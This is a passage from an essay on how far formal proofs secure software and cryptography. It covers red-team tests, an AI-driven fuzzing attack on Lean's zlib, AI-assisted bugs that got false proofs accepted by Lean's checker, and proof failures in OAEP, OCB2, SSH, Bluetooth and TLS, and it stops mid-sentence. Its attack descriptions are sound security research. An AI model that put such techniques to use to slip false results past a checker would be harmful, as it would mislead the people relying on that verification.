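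The researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs and found none, which is impressive because mature distributed systems without proofs have many. IronFleet, which had the least unproven code, also had no bugs in its connecting code. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers focused on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in the operating system or elsewhere in the trusted base. They then built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, so most of them would have been easy to find.

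### The Lean version of zlib

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in the spring of 2026 in which a researcher had Claude attack the Lean version of the compression library zlib. The researcher first deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be proven. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105.8 million executions, and wrote 48 hostile files modeled on past attacks on zlib.

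The worst flaw it found was in Lean's runtime, the unproven C++ code that supports every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, where the extra 24 are for bookkeeping. Processors calculate such sizes modulo 2^64. If a file claims to contain 2^64 − 1 bytes, the runtime therefore reserves only

(24 + 2^64 − 1) mod 2^64 = 23 bytes.

It then reads data into this space as if it had room for all the bytes claimed. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the overflow, and every version of Lean 4 until then had the bug.

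The second flaw was in the unverified code that unpacks ZIP archives. The code requested as much memory as the file specified, without checking that amount against the file's actual size. A tiny file that specified several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

Claude found no memory errors in the proven code. This only partly tests the theorem that decompression restores the original data, because fuzzers mainly detect crashes and memory errors and could miss a wrong result. Lean is also a memory-safe language, so an unproven program written in it might have done just as well on much of the test.

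### Cryptographic libraries

Many people use proven cryptography without knowing it. Firefox and Linux contain code from HACL*. As described earlier, most of the bugs in HACL* were in 1,800 lines of unproven connecting code. The company Cryspen also maintains libcrux, a newer library written in Rust.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unproven code. One of these confused the order of bytes and caused decryption failures in Signal. Another could make the code reuse a number that must be used only once with each key, the same kind of fault that the KRACK attack caused in Wi-Fi.

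The other four were in specifications and proofs. One, dating from August 2024, was a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers. A proof that the code matches the specification should have failed, but the build settings made the proof tool accept that part without checking it, according to Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company. A status document still listed it as fully verified. The error did not itself endanger users, because the code did not match the wrong specification, but the missing check could also have hidden an error in the code.

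On February 12, 2026, Cryspen replied that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. It called the library young, pointed out that only some modules have proofs, and announced clearer documentation. Kobeissi responded the same day with three bugs in what the project presented as verified. Cryspen's statement is defensible if "verified code" means only program code with a completed proof. But users also rely on the specifications and the list of what has been proved, and both contained errors.

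The two sides also disagreed about how Cryspen handled the reports. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen closed its four proposed fixes, blocked it from submitting more and then used the fixes without credit. Cryspen's February 12 security advisory does credit Kobeissi with two reports, and Cryspen credited the discoverer of two more bugs when it fixed them in March. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who wrote Cryspen's reply, as later admitting to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

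Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differ in how clearly they document the limits of their proofs and how they rerun the proofs after changes. A second paper by Kobeissi, *Verification Facade* (2026), examines the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into the proof language F*. It describes ways the translation can differ from the original code, so a valid proof may be about a slightly different program.

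In *Lucky Microseconds* (2015), Martin Albrecht and Kenneth Paterson showed that an attacker could in some settings recover encrypted data from s2n, Amazon's library for encrypted connections, by measuring how long it took to reject altered messages. The first published proofs about s2n came a year later, although people sometimes cite this attack as a failure of verification. A better example is from 2018, when Paterson and two other researchers recovered data from s2n by observing the processor's cache. By then, engineers had proved that s2n computes its message authentication codes correctly, but their proof did not cover what the cache reveals.

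### False proofs in Lean

In 2026, AI models also helped people get false proofs past Lean. Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's proof checker, the kernel, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release notes announced a fix on July 22. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. Such programs could already cheat in simpler ways, and the bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

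Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Under the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean detected no gaps in the disproof, which exploited another bug in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report, according to their *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

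This bug worked even against comparator. According to the July 28 release notes, nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have it. But nanoda had a different bug, since repaired, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Checking a proof with two programs is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems, because an attacker can write one proof that exploits a different bug in each.

A third flaw was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-5.6 to find an error in Lean's function for extracting pieces of text. By exploiting the error, they got Lean to display checkmarks beside an absurdly short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

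Like other checker bugs, these don't give an attacker a way into a program whose proof is valid. Rerunning old proofs on the repaired checker will expose any that relied on the bugs.

### How much can a failed attack prove?

Nobody found a bug in proven code, which is partly a matter of logic. If a theorem is true of the running system, any remaining bug must be outside what the theorem covers, so researchers attribute it to the specification, the tools or the surroundings. The tests are still evidence that the theorems were true of real programs. But the number of exploitable flaws in the whole system matters more to users, and few studies compare it with the number in a similar unproven system.

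A failed attack is also worth more if the attacker would probably have succeeded against a flawed system. As before, let q be the probability that some premise is false in a way an attacker could exploit. Let d be the probability that a given test would reveal this. If the test finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers q to

q′ = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

Suppose q is 10%. A thorough test with d = 50% lowers it to about 5.3%, while a superficial one with d = 5% lowers it only to about 9.5%. Repeating the same test lowers q less than the formula implies, because the attempts are not independent.

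The HACMS tests probably had a fairly high d for the attacks they allowed, since the red team had the source code and administrator rights. But DARPA and its researchers chose the aircraft and set the rules. Fonseca and colleagues and Kobeissi chose their own targets and found many more flaws, though they were also free to attack unproven code in those targets.

Most proven software has also attracted less attention than popular software. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, but far more people have examined those programs than have examined CompCert or Verdi. HACL* is an exception, since it has been in use for nine years and is part of Firefox and Linux. AI models may also be less effective against unfamiliar software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that they do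 best on code resembling their training data, such as widely used open-source projects.

The red-team tests of seL4 and the DEF CON challenge also took place years before such models existed. If a model like Claude Mythos Preview attacked the helicopter's software with the access the red team had in 2017 and failed, that would lower q more than another failed attempt by the same human team would.

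## What does provable security in cryptography show about relying on proofs?

Proven cryptography has had many determined attackers, unlike most proven software. Cryptographers have published security proofs since the 1980s. By the late 1990s they expected one with almost every new design, but some designs with proofs were still broken.

### Games and reductions

No proof can show that encryption with a short key resists every attacker, because anyone with enough time could try all the keys. In 1984 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published the approach that cryptographers still use. They defined security as a game between an attacker and the system, and assumed that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. They then gave a reduction, a method that turns any attacker who wins the game into a program that solves the problem, so no attacker can win in practice if the assumption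 is true.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, describes the standard game:

1. The attacker receives the public key.
2. The attacker submits any ciphertexts (encrypted messages) and receives their decryptions.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The system picks one at random, encrypts it and returns the result, called the target.
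4. The attacker may have more ciphertexts decrypted, but not the target.
5. The attacker guesses which message the system encrypted.

A random guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|. The scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power.

### A reduction and its loss factor

Full Domain Hash is a simple digital signature scheme. It uses a function f that shuffles the elements of a set and that only the holder of a secret can reverse. RSA provides such a function. A hash function h maps each message to an element of the set. Alice, who holds the secret, signs a message m with s = f⁻¹(h(m)), and Bob accepts the signature if f(s) = h(m).

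Suppose an attacker can see signatures on messages of their choice and then forge one on a new message. The reduction uses this attacker to reverse f at a random value y. It treats h as a random oracle, a black box that returns a random value for each new message and repeats that value if asked again. The reduction plays the part of the box:

1. Let q be the number of different messages the attacker has hashed, including the signed ones and the forged one. The reduction picks one of the q at random.
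2. It answers y as the hash of that message. For every other message, it picks a random r and answers f(r).
3. If the attacker wants a signature on one of the other messages, the reduction returns r, which is valid because f(r) = h(m).
4. If the attacker forges a signature x on the chosen message, then f(x) = y, and the reduction has reversed f.

The attacker notices no difference because all the hashes look random. If the attacker asks for a signature on the chosen message, the reduction starts again. The choice in step 1 is right with probability 1/q, so an attacker who takes t steps gives a way to reverse f in about q × t steps.

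The factor q matters at real key sizes. By the usual estimate, breaking RSA with a 1,024-bit key takes about 2^80 steps, or 38 million years at a billion steps per second. The proof then guarantees only that q × t is at least 2^80. Attackers can compute hashes on their own machines, so q can be almost as large as t. The proof then guarantees only that t is at least about 2^40 steps, or 18 minutes at the same speed. For the proof to guarantee 2^80 steps, Alice would need a key of nearly 5,000 bits.

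According to *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019), Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a better reduction for RSA, in which q is the number of messages that Alice signs. If she signs at most 2^20 messages, the guarantee rises to 2^60 steps, or about 37 years.

A loose bound does not mean that a faster attack exists. Nobody knows one for Full Domain Hash, but researchers did find one for the signature scheme MQDSS. Its proof gave no concrete numbers, and its designers chose key sizes meant to require 2^128 steps to break. In 2019, researchers found a way to forge signatures in 2^95. Koblitz and Menezes worked out what the best proofs guaranteed for a well-known random bit generator at a key size of 768 bits. One proof covered only attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number, so it guaranteed nothing. Even so, standards bodies generally ignore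 loss factors when they recommend key sizes. Such factors remain common. Bernstein (2024), for example, gives about 2q as the best available for one way of building encryption from a weaker scheme.

The proof for `store` has no loss factor and assumes nothing about which problems are hard, so it holds even against unlimited computing power. A cryptographic proof lacks this guarantee because a more capable attacker might solve the problem it assumes is hard. Koblitz and Menezes list eleven cases in which researchers found that an assumed problem was easier than expected. In one, a system was meant to take 2^80 steps to break, but its private key could be found in five minutes. Proofs about software that uses cryptography have the same weakness, so AlphaProof Code's theorems about Signal also depend on hardness assumptions.

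### Errors in the argument: OAEP and OCB2

OAEP, published in 1994, prepares a message for encryption with a function such as RSA. It became the industry standard for RSA encryption, partly because people believed that it had a proof. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random r and uses two hash functions G and H to compute

s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by zeros), t = H(s) ⊕ r.

The ciphertext is f applied to s and t together. The receiver reverses these steps and rejects the message if the zeros are missing.

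According to the supposed proof, steps 2 and 4 of the game don't help the attacker, because anyone who makes a valid ciphertext must have hashed its r and so already knows the message. In 2001, Shoup pointed out that the target is an exception, because the system itself hashed its r. An attacker might therefore be able to flip some bits of x inside the target, adjust t so that r stays the same, have the altered ciphertext decrypted, and flip the bits back to recover x. Shoup showed that this could work for some functions f, so no proof that treats f as a black box can succeed.

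RSA turned out not to be one of those functions. Shoup sketched a proof that OAEP is secure with one version of RSA, but remarked that this was "essentially by accident, rather than by design". Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues then proved OAEP secure with RSA in general, using a stronger assumption about f that RSA happens to meet. Users had relied on an invalid proof for seven years without harm.

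Users of OCB2 were less lucky. OCB2 encrypts messages and also detects changes to them. It was published in 2004 with a proof and became an international standard in 2009. In some places it encrypts a block M with a cipher E and a secret mask Δ as E(M ⊕ Δ), and in others as E(M ⊕ Δ) ⊕ Δ. If an attacker sees both results for the same M and Δ, combining them reveals the mask:

E(M ⊕ Δ) ⊕ (E(M ⊕ Δ) ⊕ Δ) = Δ.

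OCB2's designer knew this, and the proof for this building block assumes that both forms are never used on the same input. But the proof for OCB2 as a whole did not account for forged ciphertexts that make the receiver violate this condition. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that one encrypted message is enough to create a forgery that the receiver always accepts. They had been rereading the proof for educational purposes and at first tried to repair it. Within weeks, other researchers could decrypt whole messages. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in a longer *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, propose repairs with proofs, including one that adds only a single ⊕ per message.

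Koblitz and Menezes list ten major results with faulty proofs, seven of them from cryptography's two most prestigious conferences. They blame the pressure to publish, short deadlines, and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read.

### Details missing from the model: SSH and Bluetooth

SSH is the usual protocol for logging in to a remote computer. In 2002, researchers proved that several slightly modified versions of its encryption were secure. In 2009, *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, by Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, showed how to recover parts of messages from SSH as people used it and from one of the versions proven secure.

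SSH normally encrypted each block p by combining it with the previous encrypted block c₀ and applying a cipher F, so that

c = F(p ⊕ c₀) and p = F⁻¹(c) ⊕ c₀.

The first 32 bits of every packet gave its length and were encrypted like the rest of the packet. The receiver had to decrypt the length to know how much data to wait for, and could check the packet for tampering only after all of it had arrived.

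The attacker records a block c and later sends it as the start of a new packet, just after some block d. The server computes F⁻¹(c) ⊕ d and reads the first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends random data, one block at a time, until the server reports an error. The amount of data sent reveals the length. Since the attacker knows d and c₀, they can use the length to compute the first 32 bits of p.

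The popular program OpenSSH rejected implausible lengths, so the attack worked only about once in 262,144 tries, and each failure ended the connection. Against an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues carried out only an easier variant that recovers 14 bits. Still, the proofs were supposed to rule out any such attack, but in their model there was no length field, every ciphertext reached the receiver in one piece, and there was only one possible error message.

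*Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) added the missing behavior to the model and proved another version of SSH secure. Many users never switched to that version, and a scan in late 2015 found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*).

Bluetooth had a similar problem. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point (x, y) on a curve, and both use these points to compute a secret key. Each device also displays a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the two match. A 2009 proof treated each point as a single object and assumed that the number depended on all of it, but the number depended only on x. In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann replaced both y-coordinates with zero. The displayed numbers still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key of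 zero. The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi likewise exploited a step that the model in Wi-Fi's security proof had left out.

### An idealized hash function: Fiat–Shamir

In the kind of proof system behind zero-knowledge virtual machines, a prover commits to the details of a program's run, and a verifier then asks random questions about them. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for this interaction by having the prover hash the commitments to get the questions. If the hash function is a random oracle, a cheating prover can't plan for the questions.

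Real hash functions are short programs that anyone can copy. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this to attack a proof system of a popular type, as *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) explains. They put the hash function's code inside the program whose output was being proved. The program could then compute the questions in advance and prepare values that made a false output pass. The attack works whichever hash function the system uses, but it is impossible with a random oracle, which has no code to copy.

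The attacker has to choose the program, which limits the danger. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considers the situation highly contrived and expects no practical attacks. Koblitz and Menezes argued in 2019 that every known failure of the random-oracle assumption involved a protocol designed to fail. The 2025 attack weakens that argument because it targets a proof system designed for real use.

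### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have criticized cryptographic security proofs since 2004. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argue that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to misleading papers. They prefer to call a reduction an "argument" because people accept theorems without question but feel free to challenge arguments.

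One of their examples is HMQV, a protocol for agreeing on keys that Hugo Krawczyk designed as a faster version of an older one. He left out a check on the other party's key because his proof didn't seem to need it. Menezes found flaws in the proof, and some versions of HMQV were open to the attack that the check had prevented.

Theorists responded angrily. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich called the pair's claims "utterly wrong", and in a later letter he said that the journal should have published their article only as a position paper. After Koblitz repeated the pair's criticism in a magazine for mathematicians, Krawczyk and several others wrote letters of protest. In the blog post *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), Luca Trevisan invited readers to compare what Koblitz said about HMQV with Krawczyk's paper.

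Koblitz and Menezes were right that cryptographers promised too much. In the late 1990s, Shoup wrote that once a system has a proof, the only way to attack it is to solve the underlying hard problem, "Period." SSH and Bluetooth are counterexamples. But the cases Koblitz and Menezes collected are a poor argument for doing without proofs, because Shoup found the flaw in OAEP, and Inoue and Minematsu found the flaw in OCB2, by reading the proofs closely. By 2019, Koblitz and Menezes wrote that they opposed the hype around proofs rather than the proofs.

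### TLS 1.3

TLS protects most connections on the web, and for years its proofs lagged behind attacks. In 2001, Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combines encryption with tamper detection was secure, but his model left out padding, the extra bytes that fill the last block of data. Two years later, researchers recovered text by observing how servers reacted to wrong padding. The designers changed the protocol in 2006, and in 2011 researchers proved the new version secure if all errors look the same to an attacker. In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson showed that the errors took slightly different times, so an attacker could tell them apart.

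Researchers analyzed drafts of TLS 1.3 before its release in 2018, while the designers could still change them. In 2016, Cas Cremers and colleagues used an automated tool to find that a proposed feature would have let an attacker impersonate a user. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues produced the first machine-checked cryptographic proof for the protocol.

In March 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack the analyses had missed. Suppose Alice and Bob share a key, and either of them can start a connection. If an attacker sends Alice's own messages back to her, she completes the connection with herself and believes she is talking to Bob. The analyses had not allowed for one party using the same key in both roles.

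### What carries over to software

The table compares these failures with their counterparts in proofs about software.

| What failed | Cases in cryptography | Counterpart in software | Would a sound proof checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step in the argument | OAEP, OCB2 | An invalid proof | Yes |
| The model or definition | SSH, Bluetooth, TLS | A specification gap, or a machine model without timing | No |
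| An idealized component | Fiat–Shamir | A wrong contract for unproven code | No |
| A hardness assumption | The key recovered in five minutes | None, unless the software uses cryptography | No |

According to the argument for proven software, attackers will turn to whatever the proofs leave out. The attacks on TLS and SSH fit this prediction, since they exploited padding, error messages and timing without breaking the ciphers. But proofs deserve only part of the credit for the ciphers' strength. AES, the most widely used cipher, has no proof that reduces its security to a simpler hard problem. People trust it because experts have tried and failed to break it for more than 25 years.

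Machine checking would have prevented most of the failures that Koblitz and Menezes collected. They list more than 40 protocols or types of protocol whose proofs contained errors, and far fewer with inadequate definitions. But this is a count of papers, and many of those protocols had few users. Attacks on SSH, TLS, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, which have billions of users between them, got around proofs whose reasoning a proof checker would have accepted.

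## What share of past vulnerabilities would full proofs have excluded?

Researchers estimate how many attacks a sound proof would prevent by checking which known vulnerabilities in ordinary software a proof would have ruled out. Koblitz and Menezes counted faulty proofs, so their count doesn't provide this estimate.

### How to count

The researchers take a list of recorded flaws and imagine that someone had proved a certain theorem about the software. They then sort the flaws into those the theorem excludes, those it makes less harmful and those it leaves untouched. Most lists come from CVE, a public catalogue that gives each reported vulnerability a number. The share excluded is

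Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the theorem excludes flaw i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the flaw's weight. If every flaw counts equally, all the weights are 1. To count only exploited flaws, researchers would give the others a weight of 0, and to count damage, they would weight each flaw by the losses it caused.

The result also depends on the theorem. In February 2014, Apple disclosed a bug in the code that its phones and computers used for encrypted web connections. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

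```c
    err = hash_message(data);
    if (err != 0)
        goto fail;
        goto fail;
    err = check_signature(data);
fail:
    return err;
```

The second `goto fail` doesn't belong to the condition above it, so it always runs. At that point `err` is 0, which means success, and the function returns without checking the signature. An attacker on the network could therefore pose as any website. Lazar, Chen and colleagues write in *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (2014) that the bug existed for more than a year and left millions, if not billions, of devices vulnerable.

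This code never accesses invalid memory, so a memory-safety theorem would hold for it. A proof of functional correctness would fail, because the specification would allow the function to report success only for a valid signature. The table shows whether each of three theorems would rule out each of four flaws. Each theorem includes those to its left.

| Flaw | Memory safety | Functional correctness | Information flow |
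|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Apple's extra `goto` | Untouched | Excluded | Excluded |
| A program writes passwords to a log file | Untouched | Excluded if the specification forbids it | Excluded if people who read the log count as outsiders |
| Response times reveal a key | Untouched | Untouched | Excluded if the model includes time |

### Critical flaws in Linux

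*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) examined all 115 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that CVE's scoring system rated critical as of late 2017. It considered what an attacker could have done with each flaw if Linux's functions had run on seL4. Drivers, file systems and network code are part of the kernel in Linux but run as separate programs with limited rights on seL4, so a flaw in one gives an attacker much less access.

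To measure the harm, Biggs and colleagues imagined a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the screen. They counted a flaw as eliminated if it could no longer affect the application's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Two of them sorted each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements.

One flaw was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A subtraction could give a negative number, which the driver treated as a huge length, so it copied far too much network data into the kernel's memory. On a microkernel, this driver could not reach the kernel's memory, and the application would be safe even if the kernel had not been proved correct.

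Another flaw let a malicious app on some Nexus phones take over the kernel, which mishandled memory that programs may execute but not read. A microkernel also has to manage memory, so it could contain the same mistake, but seL4's proof excludes it. A flaw in a touchscreen driver remained critical even with seL4. The driver needs access to an internal connection that an attacker could use to replace the phone's startup software and take control before the kernel starts.

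Three of the 115 entries contained too little information to sort. The other 112 came out as follows:

| Effect of running on seL4 | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the microkernel design | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the kernel is also proven | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but the attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
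| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

A proven microkernel would have eliminated 45 of the flaws (40%), but only 12 of those because of the proof. This count understates the proof's contribution, because the separation between programs protects them only if the kernel enforces it correctly. An unproven microkernel would have its own flaws, which a list of Linux flaws cannot include. However, modern phones have several processor cores, and seL4's proof did not cover its multi-core version.

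The drivers, file systems and other services in this imaginary system have no proofs. If they did, and if their specifications ruled out the flaws in question, the 62 flaws that seL4 only made less harmful would also be eliminated, bringing the total to 107 of 112, or 96%. A proof of the touchscreen driver could remove one of the remaining five. Biggs and colleagues also report 96%, but as the share of flaws that would no longer be critical. Eliminating 96% of the flaws would require proofs for services that Linux provides with about 26 million lines of code, thousands of times as much as seL4 has.

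Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. This doesn't include errors of judgment, and Heiser, a co-author, is one of seL4's creators. The sorting is not always clear-cut. In the paper's text, they write that one file-system flaw threatens only availability, since the application could encrypt its files, but in the full list they mark it as a threat to confidentiality and integrity too. The sample also reflects where people were looking for bugs. The list goes back to 1999, but 74 of its 115 entries have numbers from 2016 or 2017.

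### The 70% figure

Supporters of verification often cite a higher number. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs. The figure became well known in 2019, when Microsoft reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory-safety bugs. In 2020 the developers of Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, reported the same share for their serious security bugs.

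Microsoft's products and Chromium consist largely of C and C++, so the figure doesn't apply to all software. MITRE, which runs CVE, put cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery in the top three places of its 2025 ranking of dangerous software weaknesses. All three are web application flaws that programmers can introduce in any memory-safe language.

The share of recent vulnerabilities that come from memory errors varies widely between projects. Memory checks would prevent 81% of those in the count of Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2025 mentioned earlier. Google reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, mainly because its programmers write much of the new code in Rust and other safe languages.

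A proof of memory safety would therefore have excluded most serious flaws in a large C program, but far fewer in today's Android. For new software, a safe language gives most of that protection without a separate proof for every program. Memory-safety proofs are most useful for old C code that nobody will rewrite, such as many of the libraries in the project by Anthropic and Theorem. Elsewhere, most of the benefit has to come from proving functional correctness or information-flow properties.

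### An estimate for cryptographic flaws

Lazar and colleagues studied cryptographic flaws, which memory safety hardly affects. They took the 337 entries that CVE had labeled as cryptographic issues between January 2011 and May 2014. They left out 68, including 42 that only allowed denial of service, and sorted the remaining 269 by where the mistake was. Of these, 7 were in basic algorithms and 39 were in libraries that build protocols such as TLS out of these algorithms. The other 223, or 83%, were in applications, many of which used a library wrongly. Complete proofs of every cryptographic library would thus have excluded at most 46 of the 269 flaws, or 17%.

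Something similar still seems to happen. The author of Semgrep's *Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), whose job is to read new security advisories, noticed that again and again the mathematics was intact and the code had skipped a check. (Semgrep sells tools that look for such mistakes.)

If every library and application in the sample by Lazar and colleagues had a proof of functional correctness, the number of flaws excluded would depend on the specifications. The low estimate is for specifications that require only that encryption and authentication work as their standards describe. The high estimate is for specifications that also forbid every other mistake in the sample, except for side channels.

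| Type of flaw | Flaws | Excluded (low) | Excluded (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the logic of encryption or authentication | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Missing or inadequate checks of a server's certificate | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Data sent, stored or logged without encryption | 79 | 0 | 79 |
| Weak ciphers, weak keys and keys written into the program | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| Predictable random numbers | 25 | 0 | 25 |
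| Side channels | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 269 | 37 (14%) | 254 (94%) |

Ten of the side-channel flaws were timing leaks, so theorems that included timing could raise the high figure to 98%. A theorem about memory safety alone would have excluded at most one flaw. This is partly because memory errors in cryptographic libraries, such as Heartbleed, usually get a different label and so don't appear in the sample.

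The low and high estimates assume equally good proofs and differ only in the specifications. One argument for the high figure is that the mistakes fall into a few kinds that experts have known about for years, so thousands of applications could share one set of rules against them. For example, "No secret key appears in the program" makes sense for nearly any application, unlike the clinic's rules about who may see which record.

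But applications would have to adopt these rules, and programmers who forget to encrypt passwords probably won't think to write a rule requiring it. Rules can also go out of date. In 2013 the file system OpenAFS was still using the cipher DES, although by then anyone could pay less than $100 to have a DES key cracked within a day. DES was once the official US standard, so an old specification might have required it, and a proof that the software met that specification would still be valid.

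The figures for random numbers are the least certain. A proof can show that a program gets its random numbers from the operating system rather than the clock, but it must assume those numbers are unpredictable. Lazar and colleagues wrote that no effective technique existed against insufficient randomness.

The sample is also more than ten years old, and the mix of flaws has surely changed. The estimate is more useful for showing how much the share depends on the specification than for predicting today's share.

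### Two old bugs in Signal

These counts rely on someone's opinion that a proof would have failed. Google DeepMind tested this directly on Signal by putting two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago back into test copies of the program. One bug made the program save an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two people reconnect, according to Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*. As EconoTimes reports, machine-checked proofs showed that each copy violated one of the security theorems. (Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes an article in Wired that describes the test copies as older versions of Signal.)

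A proof of a violation is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, because it shows that the theorem is false, at least for the model. A failed attempt might only mean that the proof is too hard.

However, two bugs are a very small sample. If the method caught only 22% of Signal's past bugs, it would still catch both of two randomly chosen bugs about 5% of the time. The researchers also chose these two, and a bug in group chats, for example, would have been outside the theorems. They found no new flaws in the parts of Signal the proofs covered, so the test can't show how well the method catches unknown bugs.

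### Counting attacks and losses

Flaws in cryptographic libraries are rare but can do great damage, because many programs use the same library. Shortly after Apple's bug, someone discovered a similar one in GnuTLS, another encryption library. The GnuTLS bug had been there for more than ten years and affected hundreds of software packages.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 46 library flaws affected 100 applications and each of the 223 application flaws affected one. Weighted by affected applications, the libraries' share rises from 17% to

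46 × 100 / (46 × 100 + 223) ≈ 95%.

If each library flaw affects five applications, the libraries' share is already more than half. Proving a few widely used libraries correct may therefore prevent much more harm than one would expect from the number of flaws excluded.

Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, and they prefer those that are easy to reach over the internet and give them a lot of control. An estimate based on all recorded flaws may therefore be too high or too low for the exploited ones, depending on whether proofs tend to exclude the kinds of flaws attackers prefer.

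Some attacks also need several flaws in a row, for example one to get into a browser and another to take over the operating system. If a proof excludes each flaw with probability x, independently of the others, then an attack that needs k flaws fails with probability

1 − (1 − x)^k.

If full proofs would have excluded 40% of individual flaws, they would have blocked 78% of attacks that need three flaws (1 − 0.6³). This assumes that each flaw's chance of being excluded is independent of the others and that the attacker has no substitute for an excluded flaw.

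Many intrusions don't exploit a flaw in code. An attacker may log in with a stolen password or persuade an employee to install something, and CVE has no entry for either. Antipov mentions that attackers can link their own device to someone's Signal chats without breaking the encryption.

If flaws in code cause a share s of all losses, and proofs exclude the flaws behind a share x of those losses, the proofs prevent at most s × x of the total. Nethermind estimated that about 80% of cryptocurrency losses in one year began outside the blockchain, so s was about 20% that year. Proofs that excluded every flaw in the blockchain code would have prevented at most about a fifth of the losses, and probably less, because some of the thieves would have tried another kind of attack.

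## What does a proof cost, set against endless automated search?

A proof that prevents attacks may still cost more than the attacks would. Most software owners instead keep searching for bugs and fixing the ones they find. AI is making both approaches cheaper, so which one costs less depends on how fast each price falls and how often the program changes.

### Paddy, Brian and a million bugs

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses an invented example to show why defenders do badly when both sides search for bugs. A large program has 1 million bugs, and each one turns up on average once in 1 billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian defends the computer and has 10 million hours a year, thanks to dozens of PhDs, the source code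 and help from allied governments.

With a million bugs, a tester finds about one every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one bug in a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But Anderson's inputs imply 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, and Brian would need ten times as many hours to reach Anderson's figures. Either way, Brian tests at least ten thousand times as much as Paddy and still probably misses the one bug that Paddy will use.

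Anderson considers several things that could reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but that is still far less effort than Brian needs. A single change might remove many bugs at once, such as a new compiler that prevents every stack overflow. Designers could also make the security-critical part so small that Brian can find all its bugs, but Anderson expects vendors to resist this because it makes applications harder to write. A proof combines the last two approaches by removing a whole class of bugs from a small critical part.

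AI could also help Brian directly. Suppose it gives both sides a thousand times as many hours. The chance that Brian misses a particular bug in a year is then

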